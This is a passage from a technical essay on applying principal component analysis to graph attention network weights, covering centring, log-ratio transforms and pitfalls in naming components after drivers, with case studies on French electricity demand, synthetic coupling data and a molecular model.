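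$$\ln\alpha_{ij} - \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_k \ln\alpha_{ik} \;=\; e_{ij} - \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_k e_{ik}$$

Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, derives this identity for the transformers used in language models, and the same algebra applies to a GAT. A PCA of centred log-ratios is therefore a PCA of the raw scores after subtracting their average at each node. The subtraction is essential because otherwise the PCA could pick up a seasonal rise shared by all the scores at a node, which the softmax cancels.

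With centred log-ratios, the sample in which only A's raw score fell gives loadings of −0.82 for A and 0.41 each for B and C. B and C should now have equal loadings, because their ratio didn't change. Log-ratios also suit the original GAT. In the graph where ten regions share a neighbourhood, if all the scores fall on the same side of LeakyReLU's bend, the log-ratios depend only on differences between the 12 sending regions. PCA then gives at most 11 components, compared with up to 31 for the weights.

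However, logarithms exaggerate differences between tiny weights. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 changes the logarithm by 2.3, as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The first component may then describe edges that contribute almost nothing to the mixture. A weight rounded to zero has no logarithm, although an analyst who has saved the raw scores can avoid this problem. Square roots allow zeros and, as the table shows, balance the nodes, but they do not preserve the zero sum.

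The choice between weights and log-ratios matters less when the weights are nearly equal, because the centred log-ratio is then almost the same as $d\alpha - 1$. This is probably true of the 500 feeders, whose entropy ratio was about 0.99. When one neighbour often has most of the weight, running the PCA on both the weights and the log-ratios shows whether a component depends on the transformation.

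### Several heads and layers

Campagne and colleagues used only the first head of the first layer for their plots of French attention. This keeps the meaning of each column simple but ignores the other heads. Analysing every head separately includes them all, though component 1 of one head need not correspond to component 1 of another.

Principal component analysis can find shifts that occur in several heads together if the heads' weights are placed side by side in one longer row. Two heads on the French spatial graph give 80 columns and at most 56 components, and the loadings still sum to zero at each node within each head. However, a head whose weights vary a lot can dominate the others.

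Averaging the heads first is riskier because opposite changes can cancel out. If one head moves 0.3 of the weight from A to B every summer while another moves 0.3 from B to A, the average doesn't change, and PCA on the averaged matrices won't detect either shift.

Another option is to treat each head's matrix as a separate sample. With two heads, the table then has twice as many rows, and the first component may only separate the heads from each other. Swapping the heads' numbering in a retrained model does not affect this version, but it rearranges the columns when the heads are placed side by side.

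Lee instead applies the singular value decomposition to a single attention matrix, in which each row holds one token's centred scores. The decomposition breaks the matrix into patterns shared by many receiving tokens. In one test on texts of 256 tokens, 20 of these patterns captured 98% of the variance. This result describes the structure within a matrix, not how the matrix changes between inputs.

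### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists applied PCA to sequences of matrices before the GAT existed. Leonardi, Richiardi and colleagues (*Principal components of functional connectivity*, 2013) recorded the brain activity of 28 people resting in a scanner, 13 healthy and 15 with multiple sclerosis. They divided each brain into 88 regions and correlated the activity of every pair of regions within a time window, which gave an 88 × 88 matrix. Then they moved the window forward by 2.2 seconds and repeated the calculation. They tried windows between 33 and 132 seconds long.

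The remaining steps are the same as for attention. Leonardi and colleagues flattened each matrix, combined the matrices from all 28 people, centred them and computed the principal components. They folded each component back into an 88 × 88 matrix, which they called an eigenconnectivity, and tracked its contribution over time in each person. Earlier researchers had applied PCA to the activity of brain locations rather than to the connections between them. An analyst of a GAT can similarly study the attention weights instead of the node vectors.

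Attention matrices differ from correlation matrices in two ways that affect how to read the results. A correlation matrix is symmetric, so Leonardi and colleagues needed only the 3,828 entries above the diagonal. In an attention matrix, the weight Normandie gives Bretagne differs from the weight Bretagne gives Normandie, so the analyst has to keep both. Correlations also have no fixed sum, so an eigenconnectivity can have positive loadings everywhere, meaning that all connections strengthen together. The zero-sum rule makes this impossible for attention.

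Both kinds of data have overlapping samples. Successive windows of brain activity share most of their measurements, and successive half-hourly inputs to the French model share 47 of their 48 past loads. The 17,520 matrices that a head produces in a year therefore provide much less evidence than 17,520 independent samples would.

### What to subtract, and what happens without it

Leonardi and colleagues found that when they subtracted one overall mean from all the matrices, the PCA partly captured differences between people's average correlations. They therefore subtracted each person's own mean, so the components described changes over time within people.

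The same problem arises when an analyst combines attention matrices from several training runs. If the analyst subtracts a single overall mean, the first component may show which run a matrix came from. Centring each run separately prevents this, but it also removes any lasting difference between the runs, which then needs its own analysis. Subtracting a separate mean for each hour of the day likewise removes the average daily cycle and leaves the changes between days.

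Without centring, the first component is mostly the average attention matrix. For the node with neighbours A, B and C, it is (0.41, 0.41, 0.82), which is proportional to the mean weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and it accounts for 89% of the sum of squares. The seasonal shift becomes the second component, with 11%. C, which has a loading of zero in the first component with centring, has the largest loading without it. An analyst who expects the first component to show the main change would misinterpret this result.

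If all the loadings at a node with several incoming edges have the same sign, and the edge list is complete, then the analyst did not centre the weights. Readers can use this to check published figures. Caruso, Venturin and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the RANGE of Graph Neural Networks*, apply a singular value decomposition to the attention weights of a molecular model, one head at a time, and colour the atoms by the leading component. Such a picture shows which atoms gain or lose attention together if the weights were centred, but mainly shows which atoms receive the most attention if they were not.

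An uncentred decomposition is still useful for compressing the matrices, because it gives the closest approximation to the weights themselves for a given number of patterns.

### Graphs whose nodes do not correspond

Each column of the table has to refer to the same edge in every sample. This is straightforward for the 12 French regions. It also works for simulations of one molecule, such as the 56-atom fatty acid that Caruso and colleagues studied, because every frame contains the same atoms.

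Treating each position in the attention matrix as a variable fails for a collection of different molecules, because the third atom in one does not correspond to the third atom in another, and renumbering the atoms would change the components. The analyst can instead average the weights by edge type, with one column for attention from carbon to oxygen and another for attention from carbon to nitrogen. Li and colleagues similarly described whole graphs by summary statistics of their attention. The components then describe types of edges, and an analyst can no longer trace them to particular edges.

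A smaller mismatch occurs when some samples lack some edges, as in a power grid with lines out of service. Entering zero for a missing edge keeps the columns aligned, and the weights at each node still sum to 1 if at least one edge remains. But a missing line changes the weights abruptly, so the leading components may mostly reflect which lines are out of service. Analysing only the samples with a complete grid avoids this.

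A similar-looking plot can also come from a single graph. In *Disease State Prediction From Single-Cell Data Using Graph Attention Networks*, Ravindra, Sehanobish and colleagues (2020) trained a GAT on 66,667 cells from people with and without multiple sclerosis, with each cell as a node. They used the attention weights to plot the cells in a low-dimensional space, where each point is a cell and nearby points are cells that the model relates to each other. In a PCA of the French attention matrices, each point instead represents all 12 regions during one half-hour.

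### UMAP and t-SNE

Researchers often plot attention matrices with UMAP as well as PCA, as Campagne and colleagues did in 2025 for the French regions. UMAP and the related method t-SNE place samples that are close in the original table close together in a two-dimensional plot. They can bend and stretch the data, so they can show curved patterns that would need several principal components.

Neither method produces loadings. A UMAP plot may show winter and summer as separate groups, but it doesn't show which edges differ between them. To find out, the analyst has to compare the two groups' average attention matrices.

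In a plot of the first two principal components, two samples are never farther apart than they are in the complete table. Samples that are far apart in the plot therefore differ in the original data too, but samples that are close together may still differ along a third component. In the example with three neighbours, winter and summer are 0.424 apart both in the plot and in the original weights.

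In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, a gap twice as wide doesn't mean that attention differs twice as much, a larger group of points isn't necessarily more varied, and the axes have no meaning of their own. Plots fitted separately, for instance to different layers, can't be compared by position or orientation. In their 2026 protocol, Campagne and colleagues warn against such comparisons between their own t-SNE plots and interpret only the neighbourhoods within each plot.

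They also tested whether their networks represent nearby French regions in similar ways. They correctly measured distances between the original 64-number vectors, not between points in the plot. Over the 66 pairs of regions, the rank correlation with geographic distance was 0.126 for a graph network and 0.148 for a network without edges, and neither differed detectably from zero. Some neighbouring regions did have similar vectors, so a reader could easily have inferred a geographic pattern from a few pairs in the plot. The same procedure works for attention matrices, since an analyst can compute distances directly from the 40 weights.

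### Non-negative factorisation

Another alternative keeps the weights positive. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the uncentred table as

$$X \approx G H, \qquad G \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a pattern of weights, and each row of $G$ gives the amount of each pattern in one sample. The patterns can only be added, not subtracted, so they resemble attention matrices more than principal components do. For the node with three neighbours, one solution has the winter weights and the summer weights as its two patterns. C has a weight of 0.5 in both, so this method shows large weights as well as those that vary.

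The solution isn't unique, however. The patterns (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) fit the same data perfectly, with winter as 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and summer the reverse. Each of these patterns gives one neighbour zero weight, although the model never did so in any sample. Principal components are unique up to sign, unless two have equal variance. The analyst also has to choose the number of patterns in advance, and changing it can alter all of them, whereas adding a third principal component leaves the first two unchanged.

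## What has principal component analysis of attention found so far?

Very few studies have applied PCA, or the closely related singular value decomposition, to a graph network's attention weights across many inputs. Campagne and colleagues found that attention changes with the season in a model of French electricity demand and with a hidden switch in artificial data. In a molecular model, Caruso and colleagues found one dominant pattern in most attention heads. These results show that attention responds to something in the input, but they are much weaker evidence of what it responds to or of which nodes are really connected.

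### A year of attention in France

In 2025, Campagne and colleagues computed the attention matrix of a trained GAT for each half-hour of the French data. They reduced the matrices to two dimensions with PCA and with UMAP, and coloured each point by the day of the year. In both plots, the winter and summer matrices lay in different areas, which the researchers called well-separated clusters. They suggested that attention "implicitly captures underlying physical variables" such as temperature, daylight or regional activity, but wrote that the patterns were not strict causal explanations.

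By October 2026, Campagne and colleagues had changed their interpretation. They plotted the first head of the first layer for every half-hour of 2019, a year the model had not trained on, and the matrices again followed the seasons. But they now called the separation partial and no longer claimed that attention captures physical variables. Because temperature, daylight and activity change together over the year, they wrote, the projection cannot show which of them attention follows. This reading fits the evidence better, since the colours come from the date and the plot can only show that attention varies with the date. The plot also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether the pattern would return in 2020.

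Neither paper's text gives the loadings of the two plotted components or the share of variance they explain. Without the loadings, it's unclear which regions gain attention in winter and which lose it. In the 2025 paper, Campagne and colleagues suggested that two regions might have similar attention profiles in spring and autumn but different ones in summer or winter, especially where tourism is seasonal. If so, edges from tourist regions should have large loadings on the component that separates summer from winter, but this remains untested.

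Loadings would also allow a comparison with GNNExplainer, which Campagne and colleagues ran on a GAT for the same regions, summing its edge scores by month. Links along the Atlantic coast, and among Hauts-de-France, Normandie and Île-de-France, scored highly in several months. However, that GAT was a different model from the one in the plots, because it forecast each half-hour from the conditions at that moment. A link that matters all year can also have a loading near zero.

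### How the date can reach the weights

The French models receive the position in the year as an input, so attention may vary with the season simply because the season is part of the data. In a plain GAT layer, however, an input with the same value for every region adds the same amount to every neighbour's sum inside LeakyReLU, just as the receiving node's term $r_i$ does. It can therefore make the weights more or less equal, but it cannot change how the neighbours rank by weight.

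For example, if the date lowers the sums for neighbours A, B and C by 3 in summer, their weights change from 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 to 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. These are the same weights as for a receiving node with $r_i = -3$.

PCA on a mixture of these winter and summer samples would find two perfectly separate clusters. One component would account for all the variance, with loadings of 0.81 for A, −0.31 for B and −0.50 for C. The date has no particular connection with any of the three regions, and their order is the same in both seasons. But the plot looks as if the model turns from A towards B and C in summer, perhaps because of something that happens there. A network with random parameters could produce the same plot.

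A change in the order of the neighbours would be more informative. In a plain GAT layer, such a change can only come from features that differ between regions, such as temperature or past load. This is not exactly true of the networks in the 2026 benchmark, because their layer normalisation rescales each region's vector by a different amount. Neither paper reports whether the order changes between winter and summer.

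The French matrices may also contain less information than their size suggests. For the GAT, the search in the 2025 paper chose a graph learned from the data. In the later work, that type of graph links every pair of regions, so all 12 regions would have the same neighbourhood. If the GAT also gave every region practically the same set of weights, as in the *GraphToolbox* benchmark, each point represents about 12 different numbers, repeated in every row, rather than 144. The seasonal pattern would then describe how much attention each region receives from all the others together, and could not show how the relationship between two particular regions changes.

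A seasonal pattern can appear without attention or even a graph. Campagne and colleagues compared the final vectors of a GraphSAGE network with those of a matching network without edges between regions. Differences between quarters of the test year accounted for 26.1% of the variance in the GraphSAGE vectors and 25.9% in the others. The pattern was about as strong without edges, presumably because demand and weather are seasonal in every region.

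Learned attention does not seem to improve the French forecasts either. In the tuned benchmark of 2026, the GAT had an average error of 899 megawatts, compared with 891 for a graph convolutional network that weights neighbours by a fixed formula on the same spatial graph. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The GAT may still rely on its weights, but accurate forecasts are apparently possible without the seasonal changes in them.

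### One fixed coupling

Artificial data lets experimenters choose what changes and when. Campagne and colleagues built each time series from a smooth trend, a periodic part and strong noise. The noise makes it hard for the network to do well by fitting each series separately, which pushes it to use the connections between nodes. They then mixed the series with a coupling matrix and trained GATs to reconstruct the signals.

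The simplest version used the same sparse coupling matrix at every time step. As expected, the attention weights were stable, but they did not resemble the coupling.

This mismatch doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the coupling. Suppose the mixing adds half of the second series to the first and leaves the second unchanged:

$$y_1 = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

To recover the first original series from the mixed ones, the network has to compute $x_1 = y_1 - 0.5\,y_2$. Attention weights are never negative, so the minus sign in the coefficient −0.5 has to come from somewhere else, such as the matrix $W$ of a second head. A network that reconstructs the signals perfectly can therefore have attention weights that do not resemble the coupling.

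The original GAT is also limited here because each attention head must give nodes with the same neighbours the same ranking of those neighbours. In a sparse coupling matrix, different nodes usually depend on different partners, so a single GAT head could not have reproduced the matrix if the network's graph linked all the nodes. GATv2 can in principle, so repeating the test with it would help separate the limits of the original GAT from those of attention in general.

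### Two couplings and a visible switch

In the second version, the data switched at random between two coupling matrices, $A_1$ and $A_2$. An extra input to the network was 1 when $A_1$ was active and 0 when $A_2$ was. After training, PCA separated the attention matrices into two clear clusters, one for each coupling matrix.

The random alternation makes this experiment better than the French one in one respect. Each time step had its own random draw, so a slow drift or a daily cycle cannot explain the clusters.

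However, the clusters are weak evidence that attention adapts to the coupling, because the network receives the switch directly. The switch has the same value for every node, so it can act like the date in the example with A, B and C, making the weights more equal or less equal without redirecting them. It could do this even in an untrained network. Campagne and colleagues do not report a control in which the switch varies but the coupling stays the same. If the two clusters still appeared in that control, they would show only that the attention formula responds to its inputs.

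### Two couplings and a hidden switch

The third version is harder for the network because two inputs replace the single switch. The inputs are equal under $A_1$ and different under $A_2$. Each input alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both couplings, so the network must combine them to identify the active coupling.

| First input | Second input | Active coupling | Sum of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
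| 0 | 0 | $A_1$ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | $A_1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $A_2$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $A_2$ | 1 |

No weighted sum of the two inputs can separate the couplings. With weights $a$ and $b$, the two cases under $A_1$ give 0 and $a+b$, and those under $A_2$ give $a$ and $b$. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can have one pair entirely above it and the other entirely below. The network therefore has to combine the inputs nonlinearly.

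Campagne and colleagues applied PCA to the attention matrices of each layer separately. They found no clear separation in the first layer, three clusters in the second, and two clusters in the third that matched the two couplings.

They related the three clusters in the second layer to the four possible pairs of inputs. With only three clusters for four pairs, at least two pairs must have overlapped. This could happen if the network weights both inputs equally, because the two cases under $A_2$ then coincide while the two under $A_1$ remain apart, as the last column of the table shows. The second layer may therefore have been halfway to identifying the coupling, but neither paper specifies which pairs overlapped.

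This result is stronger evidence than the one with the visible switch. To produce the final clusters, the network had to group (0, 0) with (1, 1), which differ in both inputs, and separate them from (0, 1) and (1, 0), which differ from each of them in only one. Random parameters are very unlikely to produce this grouping, but training favors it because the reconstruction depends on the active coupling. The third layer's attention therefore reflects something the network learned to compute.

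It is less clear whether the network uses attention to switch between the couplings. Attention weights are computed from the node vectors, and by the third layer those vectors probably already contain the active coupling. The weights could change as a side effect while the network handles the coupling through its messages. To find out, one could replace the third layer's weights with their average over both couplings and measure how much the reconstruction error increases. If the error barely changed, the clusters would suggest that the network encodes the coupling but would not explain how it uses it.

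The clusters also do not show that the network found the true links, because two groups of attention matrices can be far apart without either resembling $A_1$ or $A_2$. Comparing each cluster's average matrix with the corresponding coupling would test this, but the papers report that comparison only for the single fixed coupling, where the two did not match. In 2025, Campagne and colleagues concluded that GATs can disentangle hidden factors even from misleading inputs. A year later, they concluded only that attention encodes the active coupling in these data, and they tested the usefulness of highly weighted edges separately, on the British feeders.

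The evidence also consists of plots. Neither paper's text gives a numerical measure of the separation, the variance shares or the loadings for the artificial data. Neither text reports whether the same sequence of clusters appears when training starts from a different seed.

### One dominant pattern per head in a molecule

RANGE, the molecular model of Caruso and colleagues, predicts the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. It adds "master nodes" to the graph and links each of them to every atom, so that distant atoms can exchange information quickly. In the aggregation step, each master node collects a weighted sum of the atoms' vectors. In the broadcast step that follows, the model divides each atom's attention between the atom's own vector and those of the master nodes.

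The researchers analysed a fatty acid with 56 atoms. For each of the model's 16 heads, they made one table of aggregation weights and one of broadcast weights, each with a row for every molecular shape in the validation data and a column for every atom. They used only one master node and the last of the model's three blocks. A singular value decomposition of each table typically produced one singular value much larger than the others.

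Caruso and colleagues concluded that each head has a single main degree of freedom and a well-defined strategy for grouping atoms. Their main figure colours the atoms by the leading pattern for three hand-picked heads, and a supplementary figure shows all 16.

The dominant singular value may have a much simpler explanation. The researchers do not mention subtracting the mean before the decomposition, and without that step the leading pattern is mostly the average attention. Suppose the aggregation weights average 1/56 for every atom and vary around that value independently, with a standard deviation of 50%. These weights contain no grouping of atoms at all. Yet with many molecular shapes, the ratio of the second singular value to the first would be about

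$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.07$$

A plot of the singular values would show one dominant value and 55 small ones. If the means were not subtracted, the dominance of the first value is weak evidence of how attention changes, though the differences between heads may still be real.

For the aggregation weights, the signs of the loadings would help answer the question, since the loadings of a centred component sum to zero. This check does not work for the broadcast weights, because each atom has its own total, which includes the weight on its own vector, and the table omits that weight. All 56 atoms can therefore give more weight to the master node at the same time.

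Caruso and colleagues also take the patterns to confirm that the model combines information from the whole molecule. But the master node has an edge to every atom, and a softmax never gives an edge a weight of exactly zero, so the model always mixes in some information from distant atoms. The size of the weights on those atoms would be better evidence.

Adding three master nodes while keeping the cutoff for local messages the same reduced the average error in the predicted forces from 40.9 to 25.7 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. This shows that the additional connections are useful, but it doesn't show whether the learned attention patterns contribute to the improvement. The researchers do not report replacing the learned weights with equal ones or removing the most heavily weighted atoms from the aggregation.

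They also do not compare the component scores with the shape of the molecule, although they tracked a suitable measure in their simulations. The radius of gyration is small when the molecule is folded up and large when it is stretched out. If the scores followed this radius, a component could be linked to folding, as the French projection is linked to the season. This link would be open to the same doubt, because the attention formula uses each atom's relative distance from the centre of the molecule as an input.

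### Related work that stops short of this analysis

Studies in other fields have visualised graph attention without decomposing it across inputs. *CellVGAE*, a method for single-cell data, averages the attention weights around each cell and uses the averages to colour a UMAP plot of the cells. The cells' positions in the plot do not depend on a decomposition of attention. Ravindra and colleagues treated the attention matrix of each head as a graph of cells and drew it with PHATE, another method for low-dimensional plots. Two of the heads had learned very different graphs, but with only one matrix per head, there is no variation between inputs to analyse.

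Brain networks would suit PCA well, because every person's graph can have the same regions as its nodes. *Multimodal Brain Connectomics-Based Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Using Graph Attention Networks* averages the 86 × 86 attention matrices of all correctly classified people and shows the result for each head as a heat map. Averaging removes the differences between people that PCA would describe. It would be sensible to start a PCA with two of the six heads in the first layer, which scored 0.40 for their contribution to the predictions, while the others scored between 0.11 and 0.14.

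Outside graph networks, *Input-independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough* (2020) analyses transformers trained on audio. The researchers flattened each 500 × 500 attention matrix into a row of 250,000 numbers, reduced the rows to 900 dimensions with PCA, and plotted them with t-SNE. They coloured the points by head rather than by any property of the sound. Two heads attended along the diagonal of the matrix, three were usually sparse, and the others produced vertical stripes. The researchers used PCA only to make the data manageable for t-SNE and did not interpret its components.

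A more complete analysis of a GAT's attention could separate the matrices from accurate and inaccurate forecasts. *Dynamic changes in large-scale functional connectivity prior to stimulation determine performance* made a similar division in a neuroscience experiment, though its matrices are measurements rather than learned weights. It measured the connectivity between brain regions in animals just before each trial of a task, divided the trials into hits and misses, subtracted the mean and applied PCA to the flattened matrices to look for patterns related to performance.

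Climate and traffic models also suit this kind of analysis, since they can produce a long sequence of attention matrices on a fixed graph. Similar analyses may already exist in those fields.

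## When does a component correspond to a real driver?

PCA produces loadings, and the analyst names the components. Calling one "the temperature component" implies that temperature is a driver, meaning a variable whose change makes the attention weights change, and that the component isolates its effect. PCA does not test either claim, because it only finds directions of large variance. These directions sometimes coincide with drivers, under conditions that can be stated exactly.

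### The favourable case

Suppose a single driver $z$, with a mean of zero, shifts attention along a fixed pattern. If $\alpha_s$ is the list of all attention weights in sample $s$, then

$$\alpha_s = \bar\alpha + z_s\, g + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $g$ is the change in each weight per unit of the driver, and $\varepsilon_s$ is everything else that varies. If $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to $z$ and equally large in every direction the weights can move, then with enough samples the first component is $g$ rescaled to length 1. Its scores are proportional to the driver, plus noise. If the driver accounts for 90% of the variance along the component, their correlation with the driver is $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, which justifies naming the component after the driver.

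A principal component corresponds to a real driver only if the driver shifts the attention weights roughly linearly and accounts for most of their variance, and no other driver is correlated with it or shifts the weights in an overlapping pattern.

Components are easier to interpret when a theory predicts them. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that for human genetic data, each sample's position on the components follows from the average time since pairs of genomes last shared an ancestor. A geneticist can therefore work out which plot a given history of migration would produce. But two histories with the same average times produce the same plot, so a geneticist can't tell them apart from the plot alone.

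For attention, the softmax is an obvious threat to linearity. Suppose a driver adds $z$ to neighbour A's raw score, subtracts $z$ from C's and leaves B's at zero:

| Driver $z$ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

PCA on these three samples finds two components. In the first, which explains 94% of the variance, weight moves between A and C. In the second, which explains the other 6%, B gains weight from both when the driver is near zero. This second component comes from the curvature of the softmax, not from a second driver. The centred log-ratios of the same weights are $z$, 0 and $-z$, so PCA on them gives a single component. If a small component disappears when PCA is run on the log-ratios, it probably comes from this curvature.

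A driver can also be almost absent from the first component. *Noninvasive Temperature Measurements in Tissue-Simulating Phantoms Using a Solid-State Near-Infrared Sensor* reports 700 infrared spectra of seven artificial tissue samples, recorded at five temperatures. Temperature was certainly a driver, because the researchers set it themselves, but the scores on the first component hardly changed with it. PCA spread its effect over the next four components, whose scores all correlated significantly with temperature.

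### Drivers that overlap

Principal components are always at right angles to each other, but the effects of two drivers need not be. Suppose temperature moves weight between A and B, and wind independently moves weight between A and C, with equal strength. Their patterns are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), which are 60 degrees apart. PCA instead returns

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(2, -1, -1), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(0, 1, -1)$$

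with 75% and 25% of the variance. The scores on $v_1$ follow the sum of the two drivers and those on $v_2$ follow their difference, so each component has a correlation of 0.71 with each driver, ignoring the sign. A map of $v_2$ would show an exchange between B and C, although neither driver moves weight between them.

Such overlaps are hard to avoid at nodes with few incoming edges. The loadings at each node sum to zero, so a node with three incoming edges has only two independent directions, and any third driver must share those directions with the other two.

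Climate scientists have dealt with this problem for decades, because they routinely apply PCA to maps of pressure or temperature. They call the resulting patterns empirical orthogonal functions. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) stress that these patterns are distinct from real physical processes and that one pattern may mix several physical signals.

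One alternative they review is rotating the components, which gives more localised patterns that need not be at right angles, but the choice of rotation is subjective. Another is independent component analysis, which is designed to find sources that are statistically independent and not normally distributed. It could recover temperature and wind in the example if neither was normally distributed. It would be less suited to real weather, because temperature, wind and daylight all vary with the season.

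### Components with similar variances

If two components have exactly the same variance, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span describe the data equally well. With nearly equal variances, noise in the sample largely determines which pair PCA returns. A test from 1982 known as North's rule of thumb estimates the sampling error of a component's variance $\lambda$ as

$$\delta\lambda \approx \lambda \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

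where $n$ is the number of independent samples. If the gap to the next component is no larger than this error, the two cannot be told apart reliably.

The result depends heavily on how many samples count as independent. Suppose two components of French attention account for 30% and 25% of the variance. If all 17,520 half-hours of a year were independent, the error on the 30% would be 0.3 percentage points, and the components would be clearly separate. If the year contained only 50 independent samples, the error would be 6 points, larger than the 5-point gap between the components.

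Shields and colleagues show how often such components swap order. Two patterns of winter air pressure over the North Atlantic account for 14.9% and 11.5% of the variance in a reconstruction of past weather. They kept this order in one run of a climate model but swapped in another run of the same model. Two patterns in the southern hemisphere, which were only one percentage point apart, swapped in none of the runs of one climate model and in 93% of the runs of another. Shields and colleagues caution that these percentages depend strongly on the sampling.

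Training runs of a neural network start from different seeds, much as runs of a climate model start from slightly different conditions. Component 2 of one trained GAT may therefore correspond to component 3 of another, even if both networks respond to the same drivers.

### Waves without an oscillation

PCA can also produce regular waves from data that contain none. In 1978, the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues began to map the principal components of human gene frequencies across continents. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of ancient migrations. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that the same shapes arise whenever genetic similarity declines with geographic distance. The waves are therefore not evidence of the migrations, though the migrations may have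 happened.

The reason is a short piece of algebra, which applies equally to time. The component scores are eigenvectors of the table that records how similar each pair of samples is. Suppose the similarity of samples $s$ and $t$ depends only on the time between them, as $c(s-t)$, and ignore what happens at the ends of the record by joining them into a circle. Then for any wave with frequency $\omega$ that fits the circle,

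$$\sum_t c(s-t)\cos(\omega t) = \Big[\sum_k c(k)\cos(\omega k)\Big]\cos(\omega s)$$

Multiplying the table by a wave only rescales the wave, so the waves are the table's eigenvectors. If similarity declines slowly, the scaling factor is largest for slow waves, and these become the leading components. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a corresponding result for physical systems on regular grids, where the components are related to Fourier waves.

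Drifting data can also produce wave-shaped components without a real driver. If many attention weights each change by a small, independent random amount at every step, the scores on the first three components trace about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cycles of a cosine wave over the record. These components account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, respectively.

Over a record from January to December, the second of these components is high in winter, low in summer and high again the next winter. It comes from random drift, although it looks like a seasonal component. In a plot of the first two components, the points form a smooth U, and colouring them by date shows separate periods.

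French electricity demand is seasonal, so drift is unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the plots by Campagne and colleagues. But a smooth progression of colours is weak evidence of a seasonal component, because drift can also produce one. A longer record can distinguish the two explanations. With two years of data, the first two waves produced by drift take four years and two years to complete a cycle, whereas a seasonal component still repeats every year.

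Shinn (2023) reported such phantom oscillations in neuroscience data. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude more generally that PCA optimises a particular statistical property, which may not lead to the most intuitive explanation. In economics, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) similarly warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* that components of slowly changing series can suggest relationships that do not exist.

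A remedy from genetics is to model the smoothness explicitly. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with a statistical model of how similarity declines with distance, to remove the waves that this decline produces. For attention, the analogous model would describe how the similarity between two matrices declines as the time between them increases.

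### A correlation with the wrong variable

Suppose an analyst finds that the scores on a component have a correlation of 0.76 with temperature and names it the temperature component. The scores also have a correlation of 0.95 with daylight, which the analyst didn't check, and daylight has a correlation of 0.8 with temperature. Daylight alone then accounts for the whole correlation with temperature, because

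$$0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$$

The partial correlation measures what remains between the scores $t$ and temperature $T$ once daylight $D$ has been taken into account:

$$r_{tT\cdot D} = \frac{r_{tT} - r_{tD}\,r_{TD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tD}^2)(1-r_{TD}^2)}} = \frac{0.76 - 0.95 \times 0.8}{\sqrt{0.0975 \times 0.36}} = 0$$

It is 0.88 for daylight after controlling for temperature. Temperature alone explains 58% of the variance in the scores, which would look convincing in a scatter plot, but it adds nothing to a regression that already includes daylight.

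*The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population* provides a real example that is nearly as clear. The first component of the genetic data correlated with both latitude ($R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.54) and longitude (0.34). Adding longitude to a regression that already contained latitude raised $R^2$ by only 0.006.

Partial correlations can also mislead when the variable being controlled for is measured imperfectly. Suppose the analyst's measure of daylight has a correlation of 0.9 with actual daylight. If the measurement errors are random, temperature's partial correlation rises from 0 to 0.40. Temperature now appears to matter only because it carries information about daylight that the measurement missed. This problem is realistic because the length of the day can be calculated exactly, but the light that reaches the ground also depends on clouds.

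A component can correlate with daylight without being driven by it. The French models do not receive daylight as an input, so it can affect attention only through variables they do receive, such as past load. The date can also produce the correlation, even if daylight affects nothing in the model.

One test year contains only one seasonal cycle, however many half-hours it has, so a longer list of candidate variables does not solve the problem. Any two smooth variables that rise and fall once a year will be correlated unless their peaks are about three months apart. For two perfect annual sine waves, the correlation is 0.87 if the peaks are one month apart and 0.5 if they are two months apart.

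There is more information in the deviations from the season. The analyst can subtract the usual value for the time of year from both temperature and the component scores, and ask whether unusually cold January days have unusual attention. Weather also persists, so the sample is still smaller than it looks. For two series in which each value has a correlation of $\rho$ with the one before, a standard approximation for the number of independent samples is

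$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ between successive half-hours, 17,520 samples are worth about 176.

The French data cover five years, so an analyst could compute attention matrices for five annual cycles. The model was trained on the first three, but that doesn't matter much for describing how its attention behaves.

### Why a component that predicts the target proves little

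Components can also seem to correspond to real drivers when a few of them predict the outcome the model was trained to predict. Zhao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *UST-GNN*. They trained a GATv2 with two layers and two heads to predict antidepressant prescriptions per person in 4,835 small London neighbourhoods, using data on population, housing, air quality and vegetation. They then applied PCA to the vectors that the last graph layer produces for the neighbourhoods, rather than to the attention weights.

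The first two components accounted for 61.3% and 23.8% of the variance. A regression of the actual prescription rates on these two components had an $R^2$ above 0.80, compared with 0.868 for the full model in cross-validation.

A good fit is what the design of the network leads one to expect. The final layer turns each neighbourhood's vector $h_i$ into a prediction, in essence by a weighted sum. PCA only rewrites the same vector in terms of its component scores $t_{ik}$, so

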